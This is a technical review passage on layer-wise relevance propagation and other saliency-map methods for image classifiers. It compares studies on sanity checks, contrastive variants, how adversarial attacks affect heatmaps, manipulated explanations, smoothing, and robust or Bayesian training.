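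The main experiments in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" did not include z-plus, but they did include gradient times input, which in ReLU networks is LRP-0. Randomising several blocks of layers in Inception v3 left the shape of a bird visible in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the picture visible in the map whatever the gradient is, especially where the background is zero. For the same reason, someone who compares the absolute values of a clean and an attacked map could miss a change.

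Sixt and colleagues ran the weight-randomisation test on z-plus. On VGG-16, the maps kept an SSIM close to 1 with the originals even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so they also compared the originals with inverted maps and used the higher score. The same effect may explain the nearly reversed colours in Klawikowska and colleagues' map after FGSM.

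The developers of LRP replied to these tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which starts from a contradiction between two kinds of evidence. Using three ImageNet networks and 1,000 images, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies. LRP and Guided Backpropagation did much better in this test than gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the order was reversed in the randomisation test.

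They trace part of the contradiction to SSIM. For a patch from map A and the corresponding patch from map B, the index multiplies two fractions:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the average of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the second fraction is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score on the test. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

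The rest of the reply is that randomising the upper layers preserves some of what determines relevance. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make that pixel matter. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from its twelfth layer upwards and computed maps with a composite of the LRP-0, gamma and z-B rules. A lake surface and a lawn remained irrelevant, while a face, a hat and the outline of a fish remained relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if one group of neurons is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution in at most about 6% of cases.

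Some networks hardly change their output when one layer is randomised. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations around the layers, and the logits before and after randomising a late layer were strongly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay much the same. Researchers used LRP to separate the route through the layer from the skip connection, and the part of the map from the skip connection was practically unchanged.

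Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a map, but they object to using the scores to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives another reason for caution, since it found that the results depend on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed a modified version of the test.

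The reply weakens the case against LRP but doesn't remove it. The SSIM comparison between classes has the same bias towards noisy maps, so it probably exaggerates the gap between z-plus and the gradient methods. This objection applies less to the test with random relevance vectors, which compares two backward passes through the same network for the same image. Nothing in the forward pass changes, so independent noise would have to come from the rule itself. Maps for different classes should have some similarity, because classes share edges and textures, but it is difficult to see why a cat and a spaniel should have practically the same map.

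A method can pass the weight test and still fail to distinguish classes. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, and its maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the top 5% of pixels in maps for a network's two most probable classes. For most of the five methods they tested, all from the Grad-CAM family, the overlap was not reliably below half. They did not test LRP, but the methods they did test don't multiply a long chain of non-negative matrices, so class-insensitive maps evidently have more than one cause.

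### Subtracting the other classes

Since the maps of two classes are so alike, subtracting one from the other should leave what distinguishes them. Gu and colleagues turned this into contrastive LRP:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

R is the ordinary map for the target class. R_dual starts from the same total score but spreads it evenly over all the other classes. The two maps therefore have equal totals, and the subtraction cancels whatever they share. The maximum with zero discards pixels that count more for the other classes. For N classes and a target t with logit zₜ, a single backward pass gives the same result if it starts from these relevances:

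Rₜ = zₜ, and Rₙ = −zₜ / (N − 1) for every other class n

In the example network, A's map for the original input is (3.44, 2.86, 0). B's map is (3.14, 3.06, 0), which becomes (3.19, 3.11, 0) when scaled from its total of 6.2 to A's total of 6.3. Subtracting this from A's map gives (0.25, −0.25, 0), and the positive part, (0.25, 0, 0), is the contrastive map. After the attack, the same calculation for class B gives (0, 0.25, 0). The attack barely changes the ordinary z-plus map, but it shifts the relevance in the contrastive map from pixel 1 to pixel 2. The contrastive map also matches the true margin, x₁ − x₂, in which pixel 1 favours A, pixel 2 favours B and pixel 3 has no effect.

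The jump occurs because the map now explains a different class. The contrastive map for A is (0.25, 0, 0) both before and after the attack, and the map for B stays at (0, 0.25, 0). The map correctly shows why B scored higher than A, but an unaltered image of class B would produce the same map. It is therefore useful for explaining an error that someone already suspects, but much less useful for detecting one.

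The scaling also hides how close the decision was. Because it gives the two maps equal totals, their difference adds up to zero before the negative values are discarded, whether the margin between the class scores is 0.02 or 20. Without scaling, the difference of the LRP-0 maps adds up to that margin.

Gu and colleagues also tried a second version, in which R_dual starts from the target class with its output weights negated. This doesn't work in the example network because both of A's weights are positive, so negating them leaves z-plus with nothing to distribute. Both versions worked in real networks. The "zebra" map showed only zebras and the "elephant" map only elephants, even in pictures that contained both animals.

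To measure the improvement, they found the most relevant pixel for the correct class in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, covered a 9 × 9 patch around it with average values, and recorded how far the class's output fell:

| Source of the patch | AlexNet | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP (other classes) | 0.209 | 0.384 |
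| Contrastive LRP (negated weights) | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrastive versions beat ordinary LRP, but only slightly on VGG16, where Guided Backpropagation did best even though it is also insensitive to class. The test may be flawed, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method that always marks the most conspicuous thing will usually mark the right one.

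Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to spreading the penalty evenly. An equal penalty on every other class can cancel a feature that really does support the target. It also treats a rival object in the picture no differently from something that isn't there. They start the backward pass from the gradient of the target's softmax probability pₜ instead:

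Rₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ), and Rₙ = −pₜpₙ for every other class n

These values also add up to zero, but each rival is now penalised in proportion to its probability. With logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "dog", "cat" and "car", contrastive LRP for "dog" starts from 4, −2 and −2. Softmax-gradient LRP starts from 0.132, −0.096 and −0.035, so "cat" takes 73% of the penalty. The example network has only two classes, and therefore one rival, so the two methods' maps differ only in scale.

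The softmax version plausibly has an advantage on attacked images. When an attack barely succeeds, the original class usually still has the second-highest score, so it receives most of the penalty. The map then comes close to explaining why the network scored the new label above the old one. On ImageNet, contrastive LRP gives the original class only 1/999 of the penalty, the same share as each of the other 998 penalized classes.

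Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test for the second most probable class, which often corresponds to another object in the picture. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary LRP raised that class's probability, apparently because the patch tended to lie on the main object and covering it removed evidence for the competing class. Covering the patches chosen by softmax-gradient LRP lowered the probability more than covering those chosen by any other method they compared. Softmax-gradient LRP produced poor maps when an object filled the whole image, or when the target was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce. In the second case, the relevance subtracted for the other objects outweighed the target's relevance.

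Sixt and colleagues argue that subtraction does not solve the underlying problem, because it takes the difference between two maps that have already converged. In the example, 0.25 is 4% of the total, and each further layer of the same kind would divide it by five. Normalising the result makes the difference visible again, but it cannot restore class-specific detail that never reached the lower layers. The zebra and elephant pictures show that enough of this detail survives in VGG16 to tell the two animals apart. Telling two breeds of dog apart is harder, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

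### Maps of attacked photographs

The comparisons between classes make it likely that a map will stay in place during an attack, but they don't test this. Gu and Tresp (2019) tested it in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, using VGG16, ImageNet photographs, and the FGSM, BIM and Carlini–Wagner attacks. They report that the maps of the clean and attacked images looked the same for every existing method they compared. They don't name LRP when discussing the comparison, so the result is better evidence about saliency maps in general than about any LRP rule.

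They think a method that explains decisions should give different maps when the decisions differ. This is their answer to the possible reply that finding the object despite an attack is an advantage. An attack changes the order of the logits, while an ordinary map shows where one logit came from. The same distinction accounts for the difference between 6.26 and 0.02 in the example network.

As a remedy, Gu and Tresp propose a contrastive form of Guided Backpropagation. They divide each class's map by its total, separately for each colour channel, and subtract one map from the other. On a clean photograph of a sheepdog, the new map highlighted the head, and on the attacked versions it highlighted the background and parts of the body. In another example, the map stayed on a vulture's head when the attack failed and moved to the wings when the network changed its answer to "kite". They also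 altered the highest-ranked pixels of attacked images, which restored more of the network's accuracy when the new maps supplied the ranking than when the others did. They assume that the attacker doesn't know about their method.

They also show that normalisation can hide differences between heatmaps. On photographs with several objects, Guided Backpropagation's maps for two classes marked almost exactly the same pixels, but their average values differed by up to 80%.

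### A defence that relies on the map staying put

If the map of a misclassified image still shows the true object, a defender can use it to recover the right label. Brama and Grinshpoun based their heat-and-blur defence on this idea. They computed deep Taylor maps and kept only the pixels whose relevance was more than two standard deviations above the average, which they describe as the top 5%. In their examples, these pixels traced the true object whether the map was computed for the original class, the adversarial class or another of the five most probable classes.

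The contrastive maps that resembled the wrong class came from the same study and used Iwana and colleagues' code. The two results are compatible because the ordinary map shows what most strongly activated the network, which is still the true object, while the contrastive map shows the weaker features that favour the new label. In the example network, both maps for B are correct after the attack, although the ordinary map marks pixels 1 and 2 and the contrastive map marks only pixel 2.

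The defence works in four steps:

1. Compute the map for whatever class the network predicts, and keep the top 5% of pixels.
2. Blur the whole image to weaken the perturbation.
3. Put the original values of the top pixels back, so that the object's outlines are sharp again.
4. Classify the result.

In one example, an attack had made the classifier label a Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed, as an "Egyptian cat", and the defence restored the correct label. The defence needs no retraining, only two forward passes and one backward pass.

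Brama and Grinshpoun tested the defence on VGG19 with ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly before the attack. They used targeted and untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, a targeted attack based on Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser, and an untargeted boundary attack. They used 175 pairs of clean and attacked images for the boundary attack and 500 to 800 pairs for each of the others.

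Besides accuracy, they used a score from research on search engines, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives partial credit for near misses. Each class on the clean image's list of likely classes gets a value R, its share of the logits on that list. The score of a new list is

DCG = Σⱼ (2^Rⱼ − 1) / log(1 + j)

where j is the position in the list, and dividing by the clean image's own DCG gives the NDCG. Suppose the clean list is "dog" with a share of 0.6 and "wolf" with 0.4. An attack that swaps them scores 0.90, and one that replaces them with "broom" and "chair" scores 0. Ordinary accuracy counts both as complete failures.

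All the attacks reduced accuracy to zero, but the NDCG for the top class was close to 0 for targeted attacks and about 0.5 for untargeted ones. Untargeted attacks had often only promoted a class that already ranked near the top. The defence brought predictions back close to the correct class, though it did not always restore the exact label. It also moderately reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and this loss grew with the amount of blurring.

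These results support the claim that the true object remains recoverable from an attacked image, but they are weaker evidence that relevance is what recovers it. The restored pixels are mostly outlines, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produces images very similar to some saliency maps. Restoring the pixels that an edge detector selects would be a useful control.

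Brama and Grinshpoun also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. The defence doesn't blur the top 5% of pixels, so this attacker alters only those, recomputes the map and repeats. Under the usual limits on perturbation size, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and in those cases the image was misclassified as a related class with low confidence. Without a strict limit, the changes became visible.

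This adaptive attack perturbs only the top 5% of pixels, on the assumption that blurring will remove any perturbation elsewhere. But the blur was mild, with a standard deviation of about one pixel, and a smooth perturbation spread over many pixels could survive it. The low success rate mainly shows that small changes to 5% of the pixels seldom fool VGG19. A stronger attacker would design the perturbation against the whole procedure and would also try to change which pixels the map selects.

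## The view that the map can itself be steered

Brama and Grinshpoun's defence works only as long as the map keeps selecting the pixels of the true object. An attacker can try to prevent that with a perturbation that changes the map but leaves the network's output the same. If attackers can do this freely, a normal-looking map is no evidence that an image is clean, and a strange one is no evidence that the network made a mistake. In its strongest form, the view is that a map proves nothing about an input that an adversary has altered.

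### A map copied from another image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tried to give an image any map they chose. For each test, they drew two ImageNet photographs at random and computed the map of one. They then altered the other until its map resembled that map, while keeping the network's outputs for all classes nearly constant. In one example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a message that the explanation had been manipulated.

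The attacks targeted six explanation methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP, and Pattern Attribution, which weights the backward pass by patterns learned from data. LRP used the z-B rule in the first layer and z-plus in all the others, the combination that did best on CLEVR-XAI. The predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities had a length of about 0.001.

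Dombrowski and colleagues report that the maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. They measured the resemblance by structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error, but show the scores only in plots. They used the same three measures, and also compared the images by eye, to check that the altered photographs still looked like the originals. They set no fixed limit on the perturbations, such as 4/255, so their size is hard to compare with that of perturbations in ordinary attacks on the label.

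The evidence that LRP maps can be steered is narrower than the paper's overall claim. The tests on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 used gradient maps. The additional LRP test used VGG-16 again, but trained on CIFAR-10. No test covered a composite with the epsilon rule near the output. However, gradient times input is the same as LRP-0 in these networks, so the attack succeeded against two quite different LRP rules.

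An attacker can steer z-plus maps even though they hardly depend on the class explained, because they depend on the activations in the lower layers, and a perturbation can change those activations without changing the logits. An attacker might also be able to change the label and produce a harmless-looking map at the same time. The experiments make this plausible but don't show it, because the label stayed fixed throughout.

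Attackers have other ways to exploit explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone who controls the network can alter it to give misleading maps. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) uses LRP maps to choose where to perturb an image.

More recent work has extended the attack on maps to newer networks and to attackers with less access to the model. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) changed the maps of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer without changing the predicted class, using an attacker that sees only the predictions and explanations, not the weights. It tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT, but not LRP. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about models that combine images and text.

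### Why the map can move while the output stays the same

A function with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. It is a simplified version of one that Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) use in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

All inputs with the same output form a surface, which is just a line when there are two inputs. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Someone who moves along the surface therefore keeps the output constant, and the gradient turns only where the surface bends. For an output of 2, the line runs straight along x₁ = 1 up to the point (1, 1), where it turns by 45°. The table shows what happens when the input takes a small step around that corner:

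| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | (1.00, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.01) |
| Output | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LRP-0 map | (2.00, 0) | (0.99, 1.01) |
| Z-plus map | (1.01, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.01) |
| Fall in output if that input becomes zero | (1.01, 0) | (0.99, 0.02) |

Under LRP-0, the second input's relevance rises from zero to slightly more than half of the total, although neither input changed by more than 0.02. This happens because the second neuron, which was barely active, switches off at the corner, as h₁ did in the example network.

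In their 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues derive a limit on how far a gradient map can move. They divide the gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction n, and prove that for two nearby images p and q with the same output

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here d is the distance between the images along the surface, λ is the greatest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. A step of 0.02 turns the gradient by at most about 1° on a surface with a curvature of 1, but can turn it by about 57° if the curvature is 50. Two images that look alike may also be far apart along a folded surface, which allows the map to change even more.

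The factor β comes from softplus, a smooth substitute for the ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz))

The smaller β is, the more it rounds off the ReLU's corner. The ReLU itself corresponds to an infinite β, so this theorem gives no bound for ReLU networks. The 2020 paper adds a separate bound for them, which grows with the size of the weights and the number of corners between the two images.

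Both results concern the gradient, and the example shows why they don't automatically apply to LRP. The z-plus map hardly changes at the corner, which fits Gibaru and Nyiri's proof that it stays continuous there. But the 2019 attack steered z-plus maps too, so corners can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps many small, continuous changes add up over 16 layers and 150,528 input values. Dombrowski and colleagues expected a similar theory to hold for LRP but left it to future work.

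### Smoothing the map

Since a smaller β gives a smaller bound, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map with softplus instead of ReLU and leaving the classifier unchanged. They found that a β of about 1 works well. In the two-input example, the smoothed gradient barely changes across the corner, from (1.38, 0.38) before the step to (1.38, 0.39) after it.

On manipulated photographs, lowering β brought the maps back towards the originals for all six methods. Dombrowski and colleagues also considered an adaptive attacker who targets the smoothed map directly. For both the gradient and LRP, these attacks didn't get as close to the target map as attacks on the unsmoothed versions did, and their perturbations were about as visible or slightly more so. Smoothing therefore makes a map harder to steer but doesn't make steering impossible.

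Averaging maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothLRP does, gave similar protection. For a network with a single layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over a suitable kind of noise is the same as using softplus. But averaging requires a pass for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, whereas softplus needs only one. The 2020 paper also cites Rieger and Hansen, who found that combining several explanation methods often makes manipulation harder.

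The drawback of softplus is that the map explains a slightly different network from the one that made the decision. In the example, the true gradient is (2, 0) on one side of the corner and (1, 1) on the other, and the smoothed gradient matches neither. The smoothed map loses information about exactly how the network behaves at this image, but someone who wants an account that also holds for nearby images may prefer it.

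### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had attacked maps earlier without trying to copy a complete target map. They looked for perturbations within a maximum-norm limit that kept the label but lowered the relevance of the map's top pixels, shifted its centre, or moved relevance into a chosen region. In one photograph, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

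Their main tests used gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that propagates differences from a reference input. On 512 ImageNet photographs, even random changes of up to 8 brightness levels left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in common with the original map. Deliberate perturbations damaged the maps far more. These tests did not include LRP, but the attack also worked on deep Taylor decomposition in a smaller test on 100 images, in line with the later results of Dombrowski and colleagues.

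Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the large number of inputs. They consider a model with a single neuron, S = g(w · x), and show that a perturbation δ changes the importance of each pixel by a relative amount of

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

If every pixel changes by the same small amount in the worst direction, the combined effect grows with the number of pixels, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about labels. But every pixel's relevance changes by the same proportion under the formula, so a normalised map of this model would not change. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two hidden neurons whose relative influence shifts, as in the two-input example.

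For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest. In deep networks, the two can be nearly perpendicular. An attacker can then change the map with little effect on the output, and training that protects the label may not protect the map.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network, not to a fault in the explanation methods. A gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the perturbed one, and the two maps differ because the sensitivity differs. On this view, even a steered map accurately describes the altered image, and the mistake is to apply it to the original.

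This reply is convincing for gradients, which are supposed to measure sensitivity at a single point, but less so for contributions. In the two-input example, setting the second input to zero lowers the output by 0 before the step and by 0.02 after it. The network depends on that input about as little as before, yet the input's relevance under LRP-0 jumps from 0 to 1.01. The network's corner makes the jump possible, but LRP-0 turns a negligible change in the network's behaviour into a large change in the map.

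### Training networks for stable maps

If stability is partly a property of the network, training should be able to improve it. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues combined three measures for a small CIFAR-10 network. They penalised large weights, replaced ReLU with softplus throughout training, and added a penalty on the network's second derivatives, which determine how quickly the gradient changes. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range and correlated the maps before and after:

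| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained for stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP (z-plus and z-B) | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The more stable network was also more accurate, at 88.2% compared with 85.8%. The paper's full results suggest that the gains in stability and accuracy came from different measures. With softplus and the penalty on second derivatives but no penalty on weights, the correlation for gradient maps was also 0.73, while accuracy was 85.7%. Penalising only the weights raised accuracy to 88.6% but the correlation to just 0.45. A much stronger penalty on second derivatives, combined with the other two measures, raised the correlation to 0.90 but reduced accuracy to 84.8%.

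These figures measure stability under random noise, not under attack. LRP's 0.91 in the ordinary network therefore does not show that its maps resist deliberate manipulation. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues steered LRP maps made with the same two rules on VGG-16. The theoretical bound covers deliberate perturbations, but only for gradient maps. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) continues this line of work with a training method that aims to keep the ranking of features stable.

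### Bayesian and adversarially trained networks

Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti studied LRP itself under attack in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over many sets of weights, rather than the single set an ordinary network has. The probability of each set depends on how well it fits the training data and on prior assumptions. To classify an image, researchers draw perhaps 100 sets from this distribution and average their predictions. Carbone and colleagues averaged the LRP maps in the same way.

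Their theoretical argument starts from the idea that natural images occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines how the network responds to changes along this surface, but not to changes that leave it. The gradient in directions off the surface can be large and arbitrary. Attackers can exploit this, and it also adds meaningless relevance to the map.

Suppose x₂ is zero in every training image. The functions x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂ then fit the data equally well. Their gradients are (1, 5) and (1, −5), so each function is five times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. When the gradients are averaged, the x₂ components cancel, leaving (1, 0), the direction that the data support. Carbone and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs in a Bayesian network with unlimited width and training data, provided training has fully converged and the prior favours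 no particular weights.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. The theorem also applies only to images on the surface, and an attacked image is usually off it. Finally, the theorem concerns the gradient, which the researchers connect to LRP through a Taylor expansion of the whole network, but their experiments use the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules. The argument therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

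Carbone and colleagues tested MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 500 test images in each comparison. They used FGSM and PGD attacks with changes of up to 0.2, and also attacked the maps themselves, following Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues. They measured stability by the overlap of the pixels ranked highest by absolute relevance. They set the epsilon and gamma parameters to 0.1 and used the z-plus setting for the alpha-beta rule.

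Bayesian maps were considerably more stable on the two simpler datasets, across all three rules. In one MNIST example, FGSM failed to change either network's label. The top 30% of pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 0.46 in the ordinary network and 0.68 in the Bayesian one. Two random selections of 30% would overlap by 0.30 on average, so the ordinary network's map had kept little of its ranking even though its label hadn't changed. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was modest. Carbone and colleagues suspect that this dataset is too complex for its size to satisfy the theorem's conditions, and they didn't try ImageNet because it would have required too much computation.

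They also compared the stability of each map with the stability of the class probabilities. In ordinary networks, the maps changed about as much when an attack failed to change the label as when it succeeded. A changed map was therefore a poor sign that the label had changed, which counts against using map changes to detect successful attacks. In Bayesian networks, the two kinds of stability were positively correlated, so attacks that affected the prediction more also tended to disturb the map more.

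Adversarially trained networks had less stable maps than the Bayesian ones. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that the map and the label can be vulnerable to perturbations in different directions. Adversarial training may still make maps more stable, since the comparison is only with Bayesian networks, and Carbone and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to make explanations less sensitive to perturbations. But a network's accuracy under attack is evidently not enough to judge how far to trust its maps.

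The direct attacks used to test the maps were also fairly weak. Carbone and colleagues treat these attacks as an approximation of the worst case, but ran each for only 10 steps. Ghorbani and colleagues had used 300 steps, and Dombrowski and colleagues 1,500 to steer LRP maps. A longer attack might have moved the Bayesian maps much further.

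## Why the studies disagree, and what a fair test needs

These studies differ in the length of the attack, the network, the propagation rule, the class explained and the way the maps are compared, so two opposite results may both be correct. A master's thesis, *Analyse von Saliency Map Methoden mittels Adversarial Examples* (Wagner, 2024), comes closest to a controlled comparison because it applies three LRP settings to the same attacked images.

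### What each study compared

In the table, CW stands for the Carlini–Wagner attack and L-BFGS for the attack based on Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser.

| Study | Network | Rule | Class explained | Attack | Scaling or comparison | Reported change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klawikowska and colleagues | VGG16, cats and dogs | Preset A, flat in first layer | Not stated | FGSM, one-pixel | Colours, by eye | Colours nearly reversed, or altered pixel stood out |
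| Raulf and colleagues | VGG16, ImageNet | Epsilon throughout | Not stated | PGD | Variance over noisy copies | Higher variance |
| Brama and Grinshpoun, ordinary maps | VGG19, ImageNet | Deep Taylor | Original, new and other likely classes | CW, L-BFGS | Top 5% of pixels | Very little |
| Brama and Grinshpoun, contrastive maps | ImageNet classifier | Softmax-gradient LRP | New class | CW, L-BFGS | By eye | Resembled the new class |
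| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019 | VGG-16, ImageNet | Z-plus, z-B in first layer | Label unchanged | On the map itself | Similarity to a target map | Map copied the target |
| Wagner | Small CIFAR-10 network | Z-plus, alpha 2, or epsilon | Presumably the predicted class | L-BFGS | Negative relevance set to zero | Little for z-plus, more for the others |

Some of the conflict comes from how the studies compared heatmaps. A map's strongest pixels can stay in place while its colours reverse or its weaker pixels change completely. Brama and Grinshpoun's comparison of the top 5% of pixels would therefore miss many of the changes that Klawikowska and colleagues saw in their coloured maps.

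The choice of LRP rule also affects the heatmap. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) found that using different rules in different layers makes LRP maps more class-sensitive, so results for z-plus in every layer may not hold for preset A.

The number of classes affects what an attack must achieve. Klawikowska and colleagues point out that with two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong label. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the prediction to a similar class, so the heatmap may change less.

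The perturbation sizes are also hard to compare. Klawikowska and colleagues raised the strength of FGSM until the label changed. Raulf and colleagues ran PGD for 10 iterations at a "perturbation strength" of 5, without stating the norm or the pixel scale. Brama and Grinshpoun give a Euclidean threshold of 0.02 for their targeted attacks.

### Reversed colours and the sign of a single output

The nearly reversed colours in Klawikowska and colleagues' FGSM example could simply come from a change in the sign of the score being explained. They trained their network with binary cross-entropy, a loss function often used with a single output whose sign gives the class. The paper doesn't state how many outputs the network had. If it had only one, the attack changed that output's sign, and some propagation rules pass the sign down to the pixels.

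The example network can show when this happens. The following calculation is an inference from the rules, not something Klawikowska and colleagues tested. Suppose the network has one output, f = A − B = h₁ − h₂, where a positive value means class A. The attack with an allowance of 0.06 moves f from 0.1 to −0.02 and gives these maps:

| Rule | Before the attack | After the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
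| Z-plus in both layers | (0.062, 0.038, 0) | (−0.012, −0.008, 0) |
| LRP-0 in both layers | (1.10, −1.00, 0) | (1.04, −1.06, 0) |
| LRP-0 at the output, z-plus below | (0.30, −0.20, 0) | (0.24, −0.26, 0) |

Under z-plus, h₁ receives the whole score both before and after the attack, because h₂ has a negative weight. The rule then splits that score between pixels 1 and 2 in almost the same shares, 62% and 38% before the attack and 60% and 40% after it. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value gives (1, 0.61, 0) before and (−1, −0.68, 0) after. Both red pixels have turned blue, but the second map gives almost no information beyond the new label.

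LRP-0 behaves differently because, at the output, it gives each hidden neuron its activation times its weight, so f cancels out of the formula and its sign has no effect. The epsilon rule only shrinks that result, without reversing its signs. Preset A, which uses the epsilon rule in the layers above those that use z-plus, resembles the last row of the table. If the network ended in an ordinary dense layer and the software applied the preset as described, a change of sign at the output can't by itself explain the 2020 result.

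A stronger attack could still turn such a map mostly blue. With an allowance of 0.3, the input becomes (0.8, 1.3, 1.0), f falls to −0.5, and the composite in the last row gives (0.04, −0.54, 0). Pixel 1, the strongest before the attack, now has almost no relevance, and pixel 2 dominates. This change reflects a real shift in the evidence, and Klawikowska and colleagues report that the network was confident in its wrong answer.

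The paper's one-pixel attack also turned "cat" into "dog", so a change of sign should have reversed the colours there too, but the paper describes a reversal only for FGSM. This isn't conclusive, because the altered pixel may have been so extreme that the rest of the map faded. Multiplying each map by the sign of its output is a better check. In the example network, this removes the reversal when both layers use z-plus and creates one under the composite.

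### Wagner's comparison of rules

Wagner used the network and the attacked images from *Evaluation of the Explanatory Power Of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation using Adversarial Examples* (Dieter and Zisgen, 2023). The network has six convolutional layers and one dense layer, and classifies 89.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. There are 8,902 original images and 77,398 attacked versions, up to nine per image, one for each wrong class. In both works, similarity between the clean and attacked maps counts as evidence against a method, on the assumption that different decisions should produce different maps.

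Wagner compared LRP with gradient maps and Grad-CAM, using the same LRP rule in every layer. The table gives the median overlap of the top 10% of pixels, the median rank correlation and the median Wasserstein distance. The rank correlation is 1 if all pixels keep their order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If each map is pictured as a pile of sand with the same total weight, the Wasserstein distance is how far the sand must travel, on average, to turn one pile into the other. The table gives it as a fraction of the greatest possible distance.

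| Map | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, alpha 1 (z-plus) | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.080 |
| LRP, alpha 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.142 |
| LRP, epsilon 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.123 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.209 |

The z-plus maps changed least of the three LRP variants on every measure, as expected from the work on non-negative matrices. With z-plus, the original image's top pixel was still among the top 10% in 82% of the attacked images, compared with 63% for alpha 2 and 69% for epsilon.

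The results in the other rows depend heavily on the measure. Gradient maps look the most stable by Wasserstein distance, although the clean and attacked maps shared only a fifth of their top pixels. Their values were spread widely, with about 70% of the pixels needed to account for 90% of the total, so values never had to move far to turn one map into the other. Dieter and Zisgen had concluded from largely the same images that no LRP rule gave clearly distinguishable maps for clean and attacked images. Wagner's figures support this for z-plus, but less clearly for the other two settings.

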